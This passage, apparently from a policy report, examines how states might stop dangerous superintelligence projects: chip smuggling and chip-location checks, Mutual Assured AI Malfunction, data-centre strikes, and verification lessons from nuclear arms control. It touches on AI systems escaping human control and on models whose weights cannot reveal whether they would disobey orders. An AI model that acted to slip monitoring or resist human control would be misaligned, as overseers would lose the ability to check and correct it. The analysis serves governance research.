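| People linked to the server maker Super Micro, charged in March 2026 | About $2.5 billion in sales to a South-East Asian company, with at least $510 million of servers allegedly sent on to China in a few weeks | Repackaging, and dummy servers to fool auditors |
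| Huawei's processors from TSMC, discovered in 2024 | Probably more than two million | Orders placed by another Chinese company |

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who study chip controls, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies on news reports, advertisements and court cases, which don't capture successful smugglers.

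How serious the leak is depends on what the controls are for. If 16 H100s cost about $500,000, the Texas ring's $160 million would buy roughly 5,000. That many would be useful to a developer competing at the frontier, but far from enough. For a rogue AI project, 1,000 chips could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, so this one ring could have equipped five forbidden projects.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to a future treaty. Nobody was keeping a register of every chip when these smugglers were at work, and American officials had few staff abroad to check deliveries. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory. The chips could also help to confirm where they are. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip's distance from a trusted server has an upper limit:

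maximum distance = 200 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it, so a chip sold to Malaysia could not reply that quickly to a server there from Beijing. The check works only if smugglers can't extract the chip's secret key. It also fails if the owner disconnects the chip from the internet, though inspectors could treat a missing reply as a reason to visit.

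Denying chips and chipmaking machines would work best against a country with no chip industry, provided that China also refused to supply them. Denying them to China delays its projects, but also gives Chinese firms a reason to develop their own. Smuggling leaves invoices and middlemen for intelligence services to find, as it did with the Khan network's customers.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

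*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that rival powers could restrain each other even without a treaty. Under what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeds. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* makes the case more briefly and predicts that MAIM will become the default. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in that states threaten to act first rather than to retaliate. They could also act when no one has broken an agreement, so the target might not be a rogue project.

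*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states would have a strong motive to stop a rival from achieving an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. A country that achieved this might pull so far ahead that even a nuclear-armed rival could not resist it, or it might lose control of the resulting AI. American promises of good behaviour would not reassure Russia or China.

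In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would use sabotage or force to delay American development by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down.

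0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 0.25

These are one analyst's guesses, but they show how quickly a chain of plausible steps becomes doubtful. Even if each of the three steps had an 80% chance, the chance of all three happening would be only about 51%.

For the threat to be effective, rivals must have a motive to act and be able to detect and disable a dangerous project, and the other side must believe that they would.

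#### Can rivals see it?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states often can't stop a foreign AI project because they can't reliably track its progress. Spies and satellites can follow chips and data centres, but much progress comes from better algorithms and data, which are harder to observe. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it needed less computing power than they expected. A government could therefore miss a real breakthrough, or attack a rival that was only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. Spying on a laboratory also creates suspicion, since a spy who can measure the laboratory's progress can probably steal its methods too.

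Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility increases the risk of war, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They want rivals to exchange information and accept verification, which would make mistakes less likely. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that the threat would work before governments agreed on such measures, when they would have to rely on spying.

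The two sides also disagree about how fast an intelligence recursion would happen. David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI draft, thinks it might take days to weeks, which would be too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. Nobody has observed a recursion, so a cautious government would have to plan for both.

#### Can they disable it?

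Hendrycks and Khoja have a stronger case here, at least for today's largest projects. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Most laboratories have weak security, and only a few suppliers make the equipment they need.

Wildeford and Delaney reply in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a determined state could rebuild a damaged data centre or continue training elsewhere. It might eventually spread the work across many sites or move it to fortified ones. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) quotes RAND researchers who recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres if AGI requires very large amounts of computing.

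This has led to opposite advice about defence. Supporters of MAIM want data centres to stay vulnerable, so that each side can stop the other without a wider war. Delaney says someone who prefers MAIM to an American race might even advise against the strongest cybersecurity. But weak security also lets terrorists and criminals steal models. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI industry more resilient as a way to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances instead of threatening preventive war.

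Making data centres resilient to attack also makes it harder to stop superintelligence altogether, because a forbidden project can keep running in a data centre that survives an attack.

#### Would anyone believe the threat?

AI development has no moment as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a country enlarges its training runs gradually and never gives its rivals a clear reason to act. A rival's threat to act may also lack credibility because carrying it out is so dangerous. In 2018, for example, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

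Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the start of a recursion is a usable red line, and that deterrence can work without precise ones. No rival has shut down the American power grid by cyberattack, even though the United States has never said exactly which attacks would trigger which responses. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest starting with mild sabotage, which would warn the target before anything worse happened. But imprecise red lines work better when both sides broadly agree on what counts as an attack. Training a large model is currently a normal commercial activity, and Hendrycks and Khoja accept that this norm would have to change.

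Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a deeper problem. A state that stops because of a threat loses its programme, and a state that ignores the threat and suffers sabotage also loses its programme. So why stop? Let V be what a government expects to gain from superintelligence, C the extra harm it would suffer from an attack, and p the chance that its rivals would attack and succeed. Compared with stopping and gaining nothing, racing is worthwhile if:

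(1 − p) × V > p × C

If the government would lose nothing but the programme in an attack, C is zero, and only an attack that was certain to succeed would deter it. If V is nine times C, its rivals need more than a 90% chance of success to deter it. They can raise C by threatening wider retaliation, but that also makes war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM would still help against a rival that refused to stop, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose a less risky method of development. Stopping would also have some value if the other side stopped too. Delaney thinks China would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. MAIM would then be a way to enforce an agreement, which is what Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will become.

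### Force as treaty enforcement

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, members would start by controlling exports of chips and of the materials and machines for making them. If a project continued anyway, they could impose sanctions and visa bans, and finally disrupt it. Under the draft's article on "protective actions", disruption is a last resort except in emergencies, and governments are expected to appeal to the Security Council first. The article permits measures ranging from cyber operations and the seizure of chips to military attacks on AI hardware, but not conquest or regime change.

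A published rule gives the target more warning than MAIM does, and inspectors could establish whether the target had broken it. But if the United States or China cheated, only the other would be strong enough to enforce the draft agreement, which would then depend on the same threats as MAIM.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had already argued for force in a March 2023 magazine essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*. He called for an international ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, he wrote, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also thought nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. When critics accused him of inciting violence, he replied that he meant lawful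 action by states and opposed attacks by individuals.

His reasoning is easy to follow if one accepts his premise that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Suppose p is the chance that a project would cause extinction if left alone, s is the chance that a strike would prevent this for good, and H is how many times worse extinction is than nuclear war. On these terms, a strike is worthwhile only if the chance that it starts a nuclear war is below:

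p × s × H

With H at 10, the limit is 50% if p is 10% and s is 50%, but 1% if p is 1% and s is 10%. Someone who considers the loss of all future generations the main harm would set H so high that they would accept a strike in either case. The value of s deserves as much attention as p and H, because bombing has usually delayed nuclear programmes without ending them. A strike that only postponed the danger would have to be repeated, with a new risk of war each time.

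### The case against strikes

The idea of attacking data centres reached a wider audience in August 2026 through *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked in the Obama White House. The report recommends that American officials hold a planning exercise on when and how they would try to keep China from building AGI. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* makes this sound like a call to attack, but it also quotes Stokes calling missiles and bombs the "most dangerous" option. He thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

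The Chinese state newspaper Global Times took the proposal seriously. *Military strikes on China's data centers?* calls talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and points out that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. It also warns that the world's digital order would collapse if governments could label any supercomputer or power grid a strategic threat. The newspaper has an interest in presenting China as the victim, but American critics have raised the same fear of nuclear war. The attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran are weak evidence of how China or the United States would respond, because no state has bombed the nuclear facilities of a major nuclear power.

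CNAS also gives a reason to doubt that a strike would be worth the risk. It argues that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because it would still have to be turned into wealth and military power. If that took years, rivals could catch up or adapt. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what makes preventive wars more or less likely. A passage that Clark quotes from RAND's work on the subject suggests that leaders might attack if they believed, rightly or wrongly, that AGI would leave them permanently at an enemy's mercy and that they could prevent this without a general war.

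International law is another obstacle. The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority. Some lawyers also accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but a training run is much further from an attack than an army massing at the border. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance through AI is itself the aggressive act and that norms will adapt. Norms may move that way, but a government that acted on this view today would struggle to convince others that it was acting legally. A treaty could set rules for its members but could not remove the rights of a state that never joined.

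A data centre that trains a forbidden model may also serve civilians, for example by running hospital records and bank payments. There is a precedent for attacking data centres, since Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but Iran was already at war and was not enforcing a limit on AI.

Finally, a strike may come too late, because destroying chips does not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere or erase what the researchers know. An attack during training could still prevent the model from being finished, unless the developer had recent copies of the partly trained model and other chips to continue on. Wildeford and Delaney add that a rival can steal a model as well as sabotage it. Theft might reduce the rival's fear of falling behind, but it would leave two governments with the dangerous model.

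### How much time would there be?

Israel obtained photographs from inside the Syrian reactor in March 2007 and bombed it on 6 September. In the months between, Israel told the United States what it had found, the two governments discussed diplomacy and force, and Israeli planners prepared the raid. They wanted to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing it afterwards could have spread radioactive material. States trying to stop an AI project face a similar deadline, because the owner can copy the weights once training ends.

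| Event | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Iran: from the IAEA's finding of non-compliance to referral to the Security Council, 2025–26 | 15 months |
| Syria: from photographs to air strike, 2007 | 6 months |
| Iran: from the letter about Fordow to the first inspection, 2009 | 5 weeks |
| Training run of 10²⁷ FLOP on 100,000 H100s | 9.5 months |
| Training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 H100s | 3 days |
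| Copying a trillion-weight model over a fast connection | 13 minutes |

In the six months that Israel took, 10,000 chips could complete about 60 runs at the draft's limit. A ban set at 10²⁷ FLOP would give states much more time to act, but this would not help if smaller runs turned out to be dangerous.

Governments could also act earlier, when a state refuses to register its chips or starts building an undeclared site. A large data centre usually takes a year or more to build, so acting then would give diplomacy and sanctions some time to work. But the evidence would be weaker, because no model would have been trained at the site yet. If an existing data centre were secretly switched to forbidden work, governments would get no such warning, so they would have to agree on their response in advance, perhaps by automatically cutting off new chips when inspectors lost access.

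### What evidence would be enough, and who would judge it?

In the Syrian case, two allies also drew different conclusions from the same intelligence. The CIA was highly confident that the building was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because nobody had found a plant for extracting plutonium. President George W. Bush therefore declined to bomb the reactor and proposed diplomacy backed by the threat of force. Israel, which was much closer to the danger, decided that the reactor alone justified an attack.

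Governments would probably face the same gap with AI. Satellite images and purchase records might reveal 10,000 chips in a building, but to establish a breach, a government would need evidence of what the chips were doing, such as an insider's account, internal documents or an inspector's measurements. To justify force by citing imminent danger, it would also need some reason to think this particular model would be dangerous. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* reports that Stokes wants American agencies to start working out what intelligence they would need. CNAS also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems.

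Governments can reasonably require less proof for steps they can reverse. A suspicious shipment might justify holding back more chips, and an unexplained data centre might justify a demand for inspection. If the accusation were false and the owner switched the chips off and let inspectors in, the owner would lose some revenue and perhaps some trade secrets. A refusal would strengthen the case for sanctions, and other governments could see it without access to secret intelligence. It would not prove guilt, since a country may refuse because it fears espionage or an attack, as Iran says it does.

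An international technical body could examine the evidence, as the IAEA does, and leave the decision on penalties to governments. That would help if the accused were a smaller country and the great powers agreed, because the Security Council could then authorise sanctions or force. If the suspected project were American or Chinese, its government could veto any Security Council action and would also sit on the MIRI draft's Executive Council. The other power would have to decide alone whether its evidence was good enough.

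## Why would rival powers accept inspections of their AI work?

If the United States or China suspected the other of a forbidden training run, inspectors could settle the matter better than spies. But the inspectors would also see a good deal unrelated to the suspicion, and the government letting them in would know that. This problem has prevented many agreements on ordinary weapons.

### Showing compliance also shows secrets

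Two rivals that both spend heavily on weapons often end up no stronger relative to each other, so both would gain from agreeing to spend less. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that they rarely agree because inspectors who check a base for banned missiles also learn how to attack it, so states refuse to let them in freely. The usual explanation is that each rival fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival's inspectors go wherever they liked.

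Their mathematical model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. Monitoring has to make cheating a bad bet. If we leave out the model's discounting of future gains, this requires:

[λ + (1 − λ) × τ] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that the secret work succeeds before the next check, and τ is the chance that the check reveals work that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance, G is what a state gains if its cheating succeeds, and k is the cost of the secret work. The left side is the reward a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is the profit it can expect from cheating.

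Suppose S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. If the secret work has a 20% chance of succeeding between checks, inspectors need to catch at least 38% of unfinished attempts to deter it. At 50%, even perfect inspectors can't deter it, because half the time they arrive too late.

Coe and Vaynman assume that a state makes only modest progress between inspections, which was true of battleships. A forbidden AI training run might take only days, so the assumption would hold for AI only if monitoring were almost continuous.

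The agreement must also be safe for the state under inspection. A state won't admit inspectors if they could learn so much that its rival would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. When one state needs more access than the other can safely give, no agreement is possible, even if both want one.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because spies and newspapers could see a battleship being built. They never agreed to limit armies or air forces. France insisted on inspections for those, and Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how few weapons it had, which the minister responsible for the navy worried would expose the "bareness of the cupboard".

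Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman also argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors before 2003 because he feared for his life, and they reject the theory that he did so to deter Iran. The office that had hidden his weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to contact people plotting against him.

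The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that better design can make inspections easier for rivals to accept. American negotiators first demanded access to Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", but realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in American plants on the same terms. They settled for monitoring a single Soviet missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments accepted the remaining risk.

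A few groups of cases can't show how often secrecy is the real obstacle, and a government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons may use the fear of spying as an excuse. It is hard to tell whether that happened in the earliest attempt to control nuclear weapons.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to large reactors. The authority would license safer work and search every country for secret plants. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

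Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls separately. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto or let foreigners manage its industry. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet support the plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

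Coe and Vaynman's argument explains part of this. Inspectors would have toured a closed country still recovering from the war, and American planners could have learned where its factories were. But less intrusive inspections would probably not have saved the plan, because Stalin had ordered an all-out effort in August 1945 to build a bomb and showed no sign of stopping.

The two governments also could not agree on who should make the first concession. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its work while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check for secret Soviet work. A limit on AI training would raise a similar problem, because the country that was ahead when the limit began would keep its better models.

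### Three inspections or seven

A ban on nuclear tests seemed easier to verify, since an explosion shakes the ground. In 1958 American, British and Soviet leaders arranged a conference of scientists on how to detect tests, a problem the National Security Archive describes as a key issue in the negotiations. Seismographs could pick up many underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so somebody would have to visit the site to be certain.

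In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory under a nuclear test ban. The United States lowered its demand to ten and then to seven, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, written during the deadlock in March 1963. American officials said that without inspections the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests smaller than five kilotons. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that they did not all agree on the number of inspections.

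An invented example shows what the difference between three and seven was worth. Suppose 70 tremors a year could be either earthquakes or explosions, and ten of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose at random, the chance that three visits catch at least one test is:

1 − (60/70 × 59/69 × 58/68) ≈ 37%

Three visits give a 37% chance of catching a cheat, and seven give about 68%. Scientists can calculate these percentages, but they can't determine whether 37% is enough to deter cheating or whether four more visits are worth the extra spying.

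The two sides never agreed on inspections, and in July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer. The American and British negotiators then accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, with no inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Each side could detect those tests from outside the other's territory. The treaty ended most radioactive fallout from testing, but the two superpowers conducted more than a thousand underground tests afterward.

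### The bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT, which opened for signature five years later, required inspections in most of its members but not in the most powerful ones. The other members renounced the bomb in return for promises of help with civilian nuclear technology and of talks on disarmament.

These promises alone would probably not have persuaded them. States that joined also gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb. The Carnegie Endowment adds that many states could do without nuclear weapons as long as they trusted a superpower to protect them.

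Some governments still feared that inspections would expose trade secrets. West German and Japanese companies did not want inspectors in their plants while their American competitors had none. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA as well, and Britain made a similar offer. These offers made the arrangement less unfair to companies elsewhere, though they did nothing to control American or British weapons. Governments also limited the treaty to 25 years at first and made it permanent only in 1995.

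The superpowers pressured states that hesitated to join the nonproliferation regime. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to coerce some states, and could do so because most others joined willingly. Both superpowers had found that the spread of nuclear weapons disrupted their alliances. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in a discussion published by ISSF, gives more weight to Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the fact that the superpowers could by then destroy each other. On either account, they shared an interest in stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons. Cameron (2020) quotes the scholar Hedley Bull's view that their agreements preserved "the existing distribution of power".

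The United States and China could offer smaller countries a similar bargain on AI, giving them access to chips and models in return for inspections. But the NPT never required the superpowers to open their weapons laboratories to each other. An agreement that limited American and Chinese AI would have to give each country nearly that much access to the other's AI laboratories.

### Why better monitoring might not help

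In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers a fairly modest agreement between the two countries. Each would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and accept monitoring of it. Neither would have to limit how capable its models were.

Even so, monitors would want to know how many chips a site had, how they were connected and how heavily the operator was using them. From this, a rival could work out how quickly the inspected country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks were, and which sites did military work. It could also learn how a leading company organises its training, which is among that company's most valuable secrets.

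Better technology can reduce the number of inspection visits, but it also extracts more information from whatever a country hands over. Software that can spot a forbidden run in a data centre's records might also reconstruct a laboratory's schedule of experiments from them. A rival can store the records and analyse them years later with better software, so a cautious government has to guess what they might eventually reveal.

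Daley thinks these difficulties reinforce one another. A government that fears spying hands over less information, so its rival becomes less certain and asks for more access. Opponents in either country can then present every remaining gap as proof that nobody can verify the agreement. Something like this happened in the test-ban debate. Opponents stressed how well a state might muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to do this unnoticed.

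Nobody has tried to monitor AI training under a treaty, so Daley's feedback loop is a prediction. The Cold War is a partial counterexample. A proposal to limit long-range missiles failed in 1964, but a similar agreement succeeded in 1972, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to the arrival of spy satellites. Each country could count the other's missile silos from space, so neither had to admit inspectors. Satellites would help less with AI, because they can't show what chips are computing.

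Daley also points out that a government with a large lead may not want to exchange warnings. Suppose warning of a rival's big training runs is worth 1 to the leading country, and a permanent lead in AI is worth 100. If monitoring would make the country lose its lead, it should refuse if it thinks it has more than a 1% chance of making that lead permanent. It has much more reason to accept if it expects its rival to catch up within months anyway.

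In 1946, the United States led in nuclear weapons and proposed international inspections. The Soviet Union rejected them because it did not want an agreement that might keep it behind. Rival governments may therefore find it easiest to agree on AI inspections when both think the gap between them is small and unlikely to last.

### Three replies

Some engineers hope to check compliance as the sensor at the Soviet missile factory did, without revealing much else. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes software from a start-up called Lucid Computing that would run in a protected part of an AI chip. It would give only yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether someone was using the chip for training. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) are confident that outsiders can verify and independently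 audit limits on frontier AI.

Daley is more cautious. He wants monitoring to have "filterability", meaning that evidence of compliance is separate from all other information and the inspected country can check what the monitors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a determined state. The inspected country would also have to trust the equipment. China rebuked Nvidia in 2025 after American lawmakers proposed tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely, so it would probably not accept an American device just because an American company vouched for it.

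A neutral inspectorate could make this easier if it told each government only whether the other was complying. Coe and Vaynman accept that this would solve the problem in principle. But both sides would need to believe that the inspectors were impartial and that no intelligence service had infiltrated them. The CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq gives them reason to doubt that.

Another reply is that rival powers share a fear of losing control of superintelligence. In Coe and Vaynman's formula, this fear reduces G, the gain from successful cheating. With S at 10, k at 1 and λ at 50%, lowering G from 30 to 15 makes an agreement possible if inspectors catch at least 30% of unfinished attempts. If G falls to zero, the countries have no reason to cheat and hardly need inspectors.

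This is the most hopeful argument for an agreement, but each government would have to believe that the other shared its fear. They have made statements that point both ways. After the September 2026 summit, the Chinese government's account affirmed that humans must keep control of AI. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

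Governments could also exchange warnings first and leave limits for later, as in Daley's example. Each country would give up less, and surprises would be less likely. But a warning given only after training would come too late, and a hostile government could use advance notice to time its sabotage of a training run. That risk would matter more if rivals relied on threats of sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

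### Who would do the inspecting?

| Design | Who would check | Who favours it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency like the IAEA | International staff | Accascina; Guterres and Altman in 2023 | The United States and China would have to admit outsiders |
| A council led by the United States and China | Inspectors answering mainly to the two governments | Scher and colleagues | Either country could block an inspection of itself |
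| Bilateral notification | Nobody, apart from each country's own intelligence services | The American and Chinese governments, for AI incidents | A government can stay silent or lie |

Accascina, a former official at the UN Development Programme, wants the UN to have a technical presence where companies build frontier models. British and American government institutes already test models under voluntary agreements with the companies. He proposes that a small UN unit start by making similar agreements, so that other countries would not have to rely on those two governments for assurance.

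Accascina admits that neither the United States nor China seems keen, but argues that an atomic agency looked just as unlikely in 1953, four years before the IAEA began. This comparison omits that the IAEA was acceptable because it did not inspect the superpowers' weapons laboratories, and its early safeguards mostly covered nuclear plants and materials in other countries. A UN unit that tested models with the companies' permission might be about as easy to accept, but one that could enter any American or Chinese data centre would be far harder.

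Scher and colleagues would give the two most powerful countries control from the start. The advantage is that those countries have most of the chips and could pressure everyone else, as the superpowers did under the NPT. But American and Chinese officials would be inspecting each other's most valuable sites directly, the arrangement most open to spying. Smaller countries might also object to inspections run by two governments that can block inspections of themselves.

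Notification demands much less than inspection. A 1988 agreement requires the United States and the Soviet Union, now Russia, to tell each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles. The notice reveals little about the missile, and a false report would be pointless because each side can usually detect the launch anyway. An AI training run has no such visible launch, so Daley's version would need records that operators could not secretly alter and a jointly run office to examine them. Those requirements would make it much closer to an inspection agreement.

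Some sceptics think all these designs start from a mistaken comparison. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI was unlikely. He said calls for a complete ban were politically understandable, but verifying one was "practically impossible" technically. His reasons were that countries might keep their most advanced work secret, and that AI has many users, often has both civilian and military purposes, and can be built into all kinds of other systems. He also thought the Pentagon's position would matter, because American officers understood how hard AI would be to control.

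The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, regards AI as a general-purpose capability and the rivalry over it as an industrial competition for chips, factories, talent and energy. It says that treating AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap is a "category error."

Both objections apply more to an agreement that tried to cover every use of AI than to a limit on very large training runs. But if dangerous training keeps needing less computing power, Kozyulin's point about the number of users will apply to training too.

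### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Shortly before the September summit, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. After Trump and Xi met, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents, with another exchange due by November. The Chinese government referred more generally to continuing a dialogue on AI and preventing its misuse.

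Lonergan points out that these arrangements include no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. She compares them with Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps meant to keep an accident or misunderstanding from turning into a conflict. They might still have made stronger arrangements possible, but the main result Bessent reported from the Shenzhen meeting in November was the understanding about keeping humans involved in military decisions.

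That subject is much narrower than stopping a dangerous training project. It overlaps with proposals from a group of American and Chinese experts whom the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have brought together since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes two papers that group members published before the September summit. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed banning AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons, agreeing on what "meaningful human control" means, and setting up a military hotline for AI incidents.

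Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals. Calls on a hotline may also go unanswered. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused American calls during the February 2023 spy balloon incident, and says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have decided on a response, which can take days. Promises about human control would also be hard to verify. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) explains that nothing visible in a model's code and weights shows whether it would disobey an order not to launch.

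The nuclear agreements that serve as models for AI are in poor condition. No treaty has replaced New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until February 2026. The two governments suspended its on-site inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In May 2026 the NPT's review conference ended without consensus for the third time in a row, although its chair had cut the draft to the treaty's most basic principles. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that anyone can adapt the Cold War model to three rival nuclear powers. It thinks governments may cooperate more easily on the risks of AI in nuclear forces than on most other nuclear or AI questions, partly because concern about AI has created some diplomatic momentum.

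Political conditions can change quickly, however. Vaynman argues in a later book that domestic upheavals, such as a change of leader, can make rivals more willing to try arms control. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, therefore recommends starting the technical work now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, and setting up an exchange between verification experts. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley cites the same group as a precedent, but thinks an AI equivalent would have to work in short cycles and revise its methods as the technology changed. He suggests that companies and independent scientists could run the first trials without government sponsorship, testing what each method detects and what secrets it reveals.
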